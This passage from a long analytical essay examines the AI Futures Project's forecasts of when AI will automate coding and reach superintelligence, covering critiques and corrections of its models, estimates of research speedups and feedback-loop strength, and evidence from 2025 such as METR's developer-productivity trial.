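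They also had weak arguments for expecting the doublings to speed up at all. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. But titotal showed that this counts against a speedup, because shrinking delays make progress look faster from outside than it is. The authors withdrew the argument. Another was that METR's trend had recently sped up, but this could have been a temporary boost or a move to a faster steady rate. The authors agreed that the recent data were not strong evidence.

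By December they relied on two other arguments. The first, which METR's researchers had also made, is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Steady doublings would never make the horizon infinite, so if AI ever gets that good, the horizon must at some point grow faster. The second is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. An AI that gets better at these improves at many long tasks at once, so the later doublings should be easier.

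I find these arguments plausible for horizons of months or years, but they provide little evidence about whether the speedup had already begun at 15 minutes.

Lifland's intuition was that a substantial speedup would begin at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He also estimated how hard different doublings would be, without first checking what speedup his answers implied. By those estimates, each doubling would take about 7% less time than the last between horizons of hours and weeks, and about 30% less between weeks and years. If they are right, the 10% rule shortens doublings too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. The authors nevertheless concluded that they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than a 45% chance.

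titotal's broader complaint was that so few data could not support such a complicated model. METR's graph had 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and both fitted about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The authors liked this demonstration and said it would have been at home on their own blog.

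titotal declined to offer another model and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some estimate. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, relies on a guess about how long legal careers will last. He thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought that titotal demanded too close a fit to past data in several places.

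Lifland's argument is a fair defense of publishing the model, but it doesn't add support for the medians. The forecasters couldn't tell from the data whether the doublings would speed up, so they had to choose the probability themselves. That choice strongly affects the first simulation. It matters less in the second, where the time horizon is only one of seven gaps. The AI speedups matter more there, and titotal found that Lifland's median would be four years later without them.

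The authors conceded more about RE-Bench, basically agreeing that this part had no point and blaming a lack of time. titotal had objected that the simulation never used the logistic curve, and that forecasters who then had to guess the horizon and doubling time at saturation might as well have started from the present.

They also apologized for a graph on the scenario's website. It showed a smooth curve of rising time horizons that neither simulation had produced. The curve assumed that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, instead of 10%, and an error in the plotting code also distorted it. Kokotajlo and Alexander had cited new AI results as support for the curve. The authors pointed out that it rose faster during 2025 than a typical run of their model, so the same results would have looked even better against the model's actual forecast.

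As first posted, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* made its forecast look more data-driven than it was. It did not mention that the "exponential" case also speeds up once AI helps with research. In December the authors disclosed this and added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### The corrections

Lifland corrected both simulations in May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared. Peter Johnson, a reader who had examined the model, suggested or inspired all the changes. The changes moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon simulation, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps simulation.

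The largest change was to account better for diminishing returns. In the new version, each doubling of total research effort to date brings the same amount of progress, so AI that speeds up research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. This added 13 months to the first simulation and 8 to the second. Lifland also made faster-than-exponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, which added five months to the first simulation and subtracted one from the second. Giving the 10% rate a range of uncertainty added about a month to each.

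The May version still contained a coding error, which titotal exposed by running the model backward. The code gave a multiplier for algorithmic research of about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

Lifland intended the gain from AI, the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow by a constant percentage with each month of progress. With his medians, the gain starts at 0.1 and ends at 7.5. Halfway through, the gain should be their geometric mean, 0.87, which makes the multiplier 1.87. The code instead applied the constant percentage to the whole multiplier, which therefore reached 3.06 at the halfway point on its way from 1.1 to 8.5. The error greatly overstated how much AI would help researchers in the middle years.

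With the error fixed, 40 months of progress take about 26 calendar months in the hand calculation instead of 21, and 76 months take about 49 instead of 40. In the full time-horizon simulation, the fix moved the median about nine months later. Together with the May corrections, it moved Lifland's median in that simulation to November 2029, more than two years later than the original. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

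The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. In December the authors reported another mistake, in Lifland's estimate for the cost-and-speed gap. His published median was 6.9 months (about 0.6 years), but correct reasoning from the same data would have given 0.7 years by one method and 1.9 years by the other.

The corrections changed Lifland's final forecast less than they changed the simulations' results, because he had already set his median at 2030 to allow for delays from factors outside the models. The mistakes in the models justified much of that delay. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project had replaced both simulations with a single model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old ones had.

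## Why was superintelligence expected about a year later, and does that hold up?

In a separate forecast published by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027, as in the scenario, and estimated how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. Their median date was April 2028, 13 months later, which they summarized as about a year. Their 80% interval ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

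The year to superintelligence starts when AI takes over coding, so AGI falls somewhere within it. Lifland's AGI median already includes a year after the superhuman coder, so adding another year to reach superintelligence counts much of the same year twice.

In the scenario, the interval is only nine months, since OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027. The forecasters kept adjusting their estimates after fixing the scenario's dates, which they found nearly as plausible as their medians. They also wrote that AI would most likely get from superhuman coding to superintelligence within a year, but their median of 13 months made that slightly less likely than not.

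| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median date in the forecast | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 (1.5 to 10), or a 15% chance of 0 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
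| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | | 2,000 |

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. The forecast assumes that nobody trains an AI with more computing power than the superhuman coder needed, so all improvement has to come from better algorithms and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland focused on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. They thought some growth in hardware would make a fast takeoff even more likely.

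### From human years to calendar months

If the multiplier stayed the same throughout a step, the calculation would be a simple division. Four years of human work at five times the speed takes 9.6 months. But AI keeps improving during the step, so the forecasters let the multiplier rise exponentially from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. If it rises with the share of the work done, a step that would take people *H* years takes

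*T* = *H* × (1/*m*₀ − 1/*m*₁) / ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)

calendar years, where *m*₀ is the multiplier at the start and *m*₁ the multiplier at the end. To get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, this gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, which is 0.4 years, or a little under five months.

| Step | Human years | Multiplier | Months, by hand | Months, simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 | About 4 |
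| Superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 | About 4 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 | About 2 |
| Whole takeoff | 118 | 5 to 2,000 | 10.3 | 13 |

The simulation gives a shorter time than the hand calculation for the step to a superhuman researcher because of the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The four years are the median for the other 85% of cases. Counting the 15% as zero years lowers the median to about 3.4 years.

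The simulation gives a longer time for the whole takeoff. The medians for its three steps add up to about nine months, but the median total is 13 months, because one very long step can make the total long even when the others are short. For example, the 90th percentile for the step between the two kinds of researcher is 56 calendar years.

Under this forecast, AI would do more than a century's worth of human research in about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that all the software research done before AI matches a median researcher would equal about ten years of work at the 2025 pace. On their median path, AI would have to do about twelve times as much to reach superintelligence.

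### How many years people would need

To estimate the four years, the forecasters considered what a superhuman coder might lack. They gave a 15% chance that it would lack nothing, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. They gave a 25% chance that it would need new training tasks that needed no more computing power than the ones it had learned coding from, and that people would take about two years to build these. They gave a 30% chance that the new tasks would need much more computing power, in which case people would spend about five years making the algorithms efficient enough. They gave the remaining 30% to a scientific problem, such as how to learn from little data or from work whose quality is hard to check. They guessed about five years for that too, since AI researchers had overcome many similar barriers in the past decade.

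The 19 years come from a formula for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of all the research done so far raises AI's research skill by a fixed factor. They estimated that it would take ten years' worth of research to match the company's median researcher and five more to match its best one, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5, from 10 to 15. A superintelligent researcher is by definition twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median. The total therefore has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times:

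15 × 1.5² = 33.75

That is about 19 years more than 15. For superintelligence, they added another one and a half jumps the size of the last one. The formula then gives 80 years when calculated by hand and 95 in the simulation.

Both of these long estimates depend on the five-year gap assumed between a median researcher and the best one, for which the forecasters gave an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. Squaring the growth factor greatly widens that uncertainty, so the formula gives 2.3 years for the next step if the gap is one year and almost 400 if it is 25. The forecasters conceded that the million-year upper end of the final interval was probably too high, but thought it at least conceivable that progress would slow down dramatically before superintelligence if nobody added computing power.

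### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make writing code about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because people would still have to wait for experiments and think about the results. They listed several ways faster coding would still help. A company could put all its computing power behind its most valuable project, since the next experiment would always be ready when the last one finished, and this might make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Running smaller experiments and wasting less on bugs might each multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2, and running more elaborate experiments by 1.1 to 1.5. They multiplied these estimates and made a small deduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which gave 5.8. They settled on a fivefold speedup for research as a whole and stressed that it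 was just a guess.

When they extended this method to the superhuman researcher, they got a multiplier of 417. They thought that was too high and used surveys instead. They acknowledged that this result is also a reason to doubt the multiplier of 5.

For one survey-based estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined everyone at the company working 30 times as fast on the same computers, which would leave each researcher a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work 60% as fast with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research at the leading companies needs more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% gives a speedup of about 7. (Their formula gives 26% rather than 22%, which would make the speedup about 8.) They multiplied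 by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because the workers would be so alike. The resulting speedup was 26.

The factor of 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The forecasters asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. A real company already has some excellent people, so the forecasters took the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5.

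Their other estimate uses interviews that another team held in March 2024 with five current and former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked how fast AI would progress if the company had 30 copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average because the question also covered progress from computing power. They then multiplied by the same 2.5, which gave 24.

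They were surprised that 26 and 24 were so close, and chose 25. But both numbers include the factor from the eight friends, so an error in that factor would affect both equally. The interviewees were also inconsistent, because when they estimated the benefits one by one, the product averaged 14, almost three times their direct answer.

The later multipliers rely on those eight friends even more. When asked about research taste alone, they gave a median ratio of 3.25 between a company of the best researchers and a company of median ones. A superintelligent researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the best and median researchers, so the multiplier rises by 3.25 squared, or about 10 times, from 25 to 250. By the same reasoning, it would grow another 18-fold on the way to superintelligence, but the forecasters reduced this to 8-fold because they expected diminishing returns.

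The estimates of what happens once AI surpasses the best human researchers are extrapolated from differences among humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that the best people are unlikely to be at the limit of what is possible, since research ability doesn't seem to level off toward the top of the human range. That is a good reason to think AI can become better than the best people, but it is little help in estimating how much faster research would then go.

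### How much the result depends on the guesses

The table below repeats the hand calculation with other values. The row for a larger skill gap assumes that people would need ten years instead of five to get from a median AI researcher to one as good as the best, and nine instead of four to get there from a superhuman coder. The other estimates follow from the formula.

| Assumption | Months to superhuman researcher | Months from there to superintelligent researcher | Months from there to superintelligence | Total |
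|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published medians | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 10 months |
| All multipliers half as large | 9.5 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 21 months |
| Larger skill gap | 10.7 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 33 months |
| Multiplier stops rising at 25 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 45.6 | 5 years |

The simulation varied the number of human years but kept the multipliers fixed, because the forecasters ran out of time to model their uncertainty about the multipliers. The length of the takeoff depends on those multipliers. In the bottom row, where research never goes more than 25 times as fast as it would with people alone, the takeoff lasts five years, even though everything up to the superhuman researcher happens on schedule.

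A shortage of computing power for experiments could produce such a limit. A company can run only so many experiments at once, no matter how many researchers it has or how fast they think. Some critics made a similar point with Amdahl's law, a computer science rule about how much a process can gain when only part of it speeds up. They argued that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research as a whole can't go more than ten times as fast.

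Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that better researchers can speed up progress without doing the same tasks faster. An AI that chose experiments twice as valuable would double the rate of progress, even if each experiment took as long as before. This answers the argument from Amdahl's law, but the forecast then depends on how much better than people AI can get at choosing experiments. The forecasters believed there was room for at least a thousandfold improvement. Their evidence for large differences in this skill was again the survey of friends, along with the very high pay of top researchers and their conversations with people at the companies.

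FutureSearch's forecasters expected slower progress, with a median of 0.55 years from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, and one year from there to the superintelligent researcher if the superhuman researcher arrived in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated about 0.3 years for each step.

FutureSearch expected the step from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one to take longer because it expected AI to speed up the work less. This was even though its forecasters estimated that people alone would need only 11.5 years for the step, compared with 19 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. Dividing each group's human years by its calendar years gives an average speedup of about 12 for FutureSearch and about 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. FutureSearch explained that real experiments can take weeks, months or years to produce results, and that researchers need a vast amount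 of context about their organization and the outside world. As with the superhuman coder, it also doubted that companies would make this work their top priority.

FutureSearch also gave much less weight to a long delay. The upper end of its interval for the step between the two kinds of researcher was 2.1 years, compared with 56 years in the main forecast. So a takeoff of a few months and one of several decades were both less likely in its forecast than in the main one.

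### When self-improvement keeps accelerating

A fast takeoff usually needs a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which produces still better AI. Diminishing returns to research weaken this loop. Tom Davidson, who has built several economic models of AI progress, summarizes the balance between the two effects in a number called *r*, the number of times AI software becomes twice as good each time the total amount of research doubles.

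Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling its ability doubles the speed of the work. Each doubling of ability then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast. The ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, which the AI Futures Project calls *b*, is therefore:

*b* = 2^(1/*r*) / 2

If *r* is 1, *b* is also 1 and each doubling takes the same amount of time. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes more time than the last.

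Davidson's best guess for *r* was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by April 2025. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before if *r* is 2, and 89% as long if it is 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates implied an *r* of about 4 up to the superhuman researcher, at which each doubling takes 59% as long as the one before, and a lower *r* after that. The AI Futures Project later calculated that *r* was 2.77 and 1.56 at different points in the April model.

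Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed with Davidson mostly about how to measure progress. Davidson mainly looks at how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old AI. They thought it was also important to ask how much more computing power an old algorithm would need to match a new AI. That amount could be far larger, or even infinite, because some old methods might never reach the new level. Davidson doubles his estimate of *r* to allow for this, but they thought this adjustment was too small. They may be right, but Davidson's measure is backed by data, and they admitted that theirs is harder to apply.

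According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson thought there was a 50% chance that full automation of AI research would compress three years of normal AI progress into one year. That is a much weaker claim than theirs, partly because it doesn't imply that three years of progress would be enough for superintelligence.

Davidson and Houlden later published a more detailed model of how fast and how large a software intelligence explosion would be. They express every gain as an increase in the number of researchers working in parallel, which the AI Futures Project considers an unnatural way to measure an AI that chooses better experiments. The project also prefers its own model because that model includes growth in computing power, whereas Davidson and Houlden considered only software.

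Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* distinguishes fast progress from accelerating progress. Soon after AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today, so progress will be much faster than it is now. Whether it then keeps accelerating depends on diminishing returns. AI could therefore improve very quickly for a while even if *r* is below 1.

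Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch, an organization that studies trends in AI, were more pessimistic. They argued that *r* is probably near or below 1 when one accounts for the need for experiments and data. Even if *r* started above 1, they expected it to fall below 1 soon, so an explosion would improve software efficiency less than tenfold. By default, Epoch's model capped software efficiency at 10,000 times the current level, while Davidson's capped it at a trillion times. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought Epoch's cap was far too low, but neither side could measure the actual limit.

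### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's model, published at the end of 2025, predicts a slower median takeoff. It starts from the automated coder and also tracks research taste. How soon a superhuman researcher arrives depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. Once that researcher arrives, the research no longer needs people, and better coding matters less and less because computing power limits the number of experiments.

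The project calls the condition for self-sustaining acceleration a *taste-only singularity*, in which better research taste would make each doubling of the progress multiplier take less time than the last, without more computing power or better coding. To test for it, the forecasters combine how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than median researchers do, how quickly AI's research taste improves, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

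Lifland's median values do not meet this condition. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so *b* is 1.2, compared with about 0.7 in the April model. A thousandfold increase in the multiplier takes ten doublings, which together last 26 times as long as the first when *b* is 1.2, but only 3.2 times as long when it is 0.7.

The forecasters were very unsure of this value. The doublings got faster in 38% of their simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in the April model. Growth in computing power and further automation of coding also help, so a takeoff can be fast even when taste alone would not be enough, and fewer takeoffs stall for decades in the new model.

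Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. In April the forecasters worked backward from their guess about how long people would take to build a superhuman researcher. In December they used data on how quickly AI had gone from matching weak human performers to matching the best on a variety of other measures. These data are better evidence than a guess, though research taste may not improve the way the abilities they measure did.

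With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his final forecast because the model leaves out the automation of hardware and the wider economy, and because companies with vast amounts of AI labor could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. His median gap was therefore between one and three years.

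These figures are not quite comparable with April's because they start from an easier milestone. When measured from the superhuman coder, the December model gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the April median, well below the 50% that a median implies. A takeoff of about a year was now faster than the median forecast, but still not unlikely.

How quickly AI improves after coding is automated also depends on when that happens. Among simulations where the superhuman coder arrived in 2027, 35% had doublings that sped up more than in the April model, about twice the share in all simulations. The same conditions that make AI good at coding early tend to make it improve quickly afterward. April's forecast assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027, so it doesn't justify simply adding a year to a date in the 2030s.

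Kokotajlo was not sure this relationship holds. He suspected a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated huge amounts of computing power by then. His general view of takeoff was similar to Lifland's, and he too shifted some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He expected little new evidence about takeoff during the following year, and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more than the exact numbers.

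Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also tried a much simpler calculation. They found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the takeoff the scenario places in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. But this assumes that a takeoff would slow by the same proportion as ordinary progress. Progress in 2025 depended mostly on human researchers and growing computing power, so it is weak evidence of how fast progress would be after AI replaces the researchers.

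### Time to retrain

Until August 2026, in the AI Futures Project's model, software improvements made AI better as soon as researchers discovered them. In practice, a company has to train an AI with a new method before it can benefit. The project added these training runs to its model that month, which made the predicted takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely.

A mathematical analysis, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why such delays matter. Its central quantity is the generation time, the time from one AI to its improved successor. Growth can head toward infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. If every generation takes at least a few weeks to train, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't explode in this sense.

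This is a serious problem for the last step of the April forecast, in which AI does 95 years of human research in about two months. Kokotajlo and Lifland had partly anticipated it. In their scenario, once OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, it mostly continues training its existing AI instead of starting from scratch. That saves time, but OpenBrain still has to do some training with new discoveries before they can help make the next ones.

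A takeoff of about a year leaves room for several training runs, so the August change weakens that forecast less than it weakens forecasts of weeks or a few months. Halstead, who gave his own forecasts for the first time in that update, also adjusted by hand for a 25% chance that unknown delays would rule out getting from automated coding to AGI in less than six months. He shortened many of the slowest takeoffs as well, because the model ignores AI's effect on chip research and manufacturing, and he thought that effect would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely.

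### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that there will be a sudden takeoff. Naam, a science fiction writer and futurist who correctly predicted the rapid fall in the cost of solar power, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. But he estimates, from the best data available in September 2026, that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. By that estimate, each round of improvement contributes far too little to the next to keep progress accelerating, even if AI does all the work.

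He points out that companies have needed exponentially more resources to maintain the pace of progress. If ideas keep getting harder to find, better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown, and may do little to speed progress up. He also argues that impressive benchmark results lead to much smaller gains in real research.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a related argument that friction grows as a company adds computing power and AI agents to a problem, because the agents repeat more of one another's work and more of the effort is lost. It also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who used the term "complexity brake" for the growing difficulty of making further progress in understanding intelligence.

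The AI Futures Project's models already include diminishing returns, which is why people would need 4 years for the first step and 95 for the last in the April forecast. The disagreement is about how strongly returns diminish. Naam's estimate would correspond to an *r* far below 1 in Davidson's terms, if both measure the loop in a comparable way. Lifland's median values in December put *r* at about 0.8, which makes the loop slightly too weak to sustain itself through taste alone. On this point, then, Naam and Lifland differ less than their conclusions suggest. Lifland still expected growing computing power and automation of the wider economy to lead to superintelligence within a few years.

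Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's article, remained agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions. He also wondered how much the debate matters in practice, since AI is already superhuman in many respects and, he wrote, the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without an explosion. That is a reasonable point about the long run, but governments and companies would be in a very different position with one year to react than with ten.

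Part of Naam's case soon looked weaker. He had seen no sign of runaway acceleration, but in November METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also found no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But a faster pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because people still direct the research and one doubling of the pace doesn't guarantee another. Naam himself had said that he could be wrong and that the field needed better data.

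### From AI research to everything else

After METR's report, the one-year figure became prominent again. Davidson's simple model predicted superintelligence in around a year if a software intelligence explosion occurred. Lifland and colleagues used it as one of several reasons to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the forecaster. To give chances that high, they almost certainly thought it quite likely that AGI would follow the superhuman researcher within months.

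In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) questioned that last step. The AI Futures Project's model treats the move from superhuman AI research to expertise in every other field as one more advance in AI research. People who expect a slow takeoff often argue instead that AI will need data from those other fields, and that better algorithms can't shorten the time it takes to collect them. Tadepalli finds this plausible but has not taken a firm position. He mainly argues that METR's results shouldn't change the mind of anyone who expects AI to get stuck at the next stage, because METR measured the automation of AI research.

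This objection is separate from the ones about computing power and diminishing returns. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that extending superhuman ability from AI research to all other cognitive work would take about half as much progress as the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher. They divided this work, like the rest, by a multiplier of 250 or more, which left only weeks. But if AI must wait two years for data from laboratories, courts or factories, faster AI research would not shorten the wait, and the forecast takeoff would take roughly three times as long.

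Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* similarly questions whether human-level AI could lead to an intelligence explosion in under a year.

The forecasters had given some reasons to expect a shorter delay. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that AI research requires broad abilities, many of which would carry over to other fields, especially if companies trained the AI on tasks designed to teach general skills. They also expected AI-generated data to replace some of the data that people now collect. In December Kokotajlo added that AI might make up for using data inefficiently by learning from all its copies already working in the economy. He expected that faster AI research would then soon produce methods that need less data.

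That last reply is the strongest, because human experts master their professions with far less data than today's AI needs. If automated researchers found a way for AI to learn as efficiently, existing records and a short period of practice might be enough for many jobs. But the reply works better for law or accounting than for fields where nobody has the data yet. A drug researcher still has to wait several years to find out whether a treatment works over that period, however little data the AI needs.

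The expected date also depends on how superintelligence is defined. The April definition required AI to far surpass the best people at every cognitive task, so the date depended on the field where AI improved most slowly. The December definition requires this only at virtually all tasks, so AI could qualify while still lacking the data it needs in a few fields. Neither METR's report nor the surveys behind the multipliers tested how well research ability converts into general ability.

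## Why did the estimates move later during 2025?

The forecasters moved their dates later mostly because they changed their models, and partly because AI progressed somewhat more slowly in 2025 than Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. When the AI Futures Project published its new model in December, it wrote that better modeling had changed its members' views more than the year's new evidence had.

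The AI Futures Project later listed the reasons for each revision of the two men's AGI medians.

| Revision | Change in AGI median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, February | 1 year later | Mainly the benchmarks-and-gaps argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing |
| Lifland, April | 1 year earlier | The two simulations gave 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder |
| Lifland, July | 2 years later | Corrections to the simulations, and a trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
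| Kokotajlo, August | 1.5 years later | A conversation with Greenblatt, whose review of the year he broadly agreed with |
| Kokotajlo, November | Half a year later | Events were running somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario |
| Lifland, November | 2 years later | Early results from the new model |

Lifland added four years to his estimate between April and November, two of them because of the new model. He gave two reasons for the other two years without saying how much each contributed, but one of them, the corrections, had alone moved his simulations by more than a year. The new model and the corrections therefore account for well over half of his change.

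The two years Kokotajlo added in August and November, by contrast, were responses to events, or to Greenblatt's reading of them. Even when he credited an argument in February, he said he probably found it convincing because of events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which an AI learns from vast amounts of text. By December, though, he too was mostly relying on the new model.

### A fast year without a large jump

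At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks whose results are easy to check. AI companies were doing far more reinforcement learning, in which an AI practices tasks and learns from its successes, and several were training much larger models. In his August review for Redwood Research, he wrote that AI might have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then if all this had gone very well.

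AI progress did not slow in 2025, as measured by time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete). Time horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. That was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps. Greenblatt thought the faster rate might come from a single model, OpenAI's o3, with progress since then closer to the old average.

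A faster trend could still lengthen his forecast because he had given some weight to a much faster one. Suppose that at the start of the year a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a breakthrough year, after which full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 would be 60% likely. Without the breakthrough, it would be only 10% likely. The overall probability is:

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

If the year turns out merely good, the forecaster might lower the 30% to 10%, which would reduce the overall probability to 15%. I made up these inputs, but the totals are Greenblatt's from January and August.

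He based his own reasoning on the time horizon, which he expected to double every 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, AI would take four years, or between eight and nine doublings, to reach an 80% horizon of one month, the point at which he thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. At the 2025 rate of one doubling every 135 days, it would still take until late 2028. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance.

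Greenblatt thought that going from a one-month horizon to full automation of research engineering would probably take more than a year, and his median estimate was about two years. Automating the rest of AI research might take another three months to a year and a half. So even if 2025's unusually fast pace had continued, he would have expected full automation well after the start of 2029.

For later dates, the same evidence was mixed. A year on or above the trend made it less likely that AI progress would level off soon after GPT-4, which was a reason to raise the probability of full automation by 2033. He thought the missing jump slightly outweighed this, so he lowered that probability by only five percentage points.

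One reader suspected Greenblatt of reading too much into GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than impressive. Greenblatt replied on the Redwood Research blog that most of the change in his forecast came from the year as a whole, and that the release had just prompted him to write it up. That answers the objection, but his review still depended heavily on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he estimated that AI's 50% horizon on large, easy-to-verify software tasks was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when he had expected it to be about four times as long.

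Forecasters generally predicted higher benchmark scores for 2025 than AI achieved. Epoch AI thought this gave them little reason to change their views as a group, although individuals might have more reason to. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 had tended to make the boldest predictions, so the results counted most against them.

Kokotajlo was one of those people, but he still gave about a 35% chance that the horizon would double twice as fast, on average, as Greenblatt expected until it reached one month, because each doubling would be easier than the last. Greenblatt gave this a 10% to 15% chance.

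### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Lifland's other piece of evidence in July was what he called "downlift", the opposite of the uplift programmers were supposed to get from AI. METR had just published a randomized trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided for each task whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

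The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, yet afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings and interviews suggested several causes. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code. AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge the programmers had built up. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

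The result matters to forecasts because of the feedback loop. Lifland's April simulations assumed that AI was already making algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast and that this speedup would grow. Estimates of current speedups come largely from people at AI companies describing their own work. If programmers can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all, those reports are poor evidence, and the feedback may have started later than the simulations assumed.

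But the trial did not establish how much AI helped AI researchers. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in time ran from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been tiny. Becker and colleagues also warned that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and much research code fits that description.

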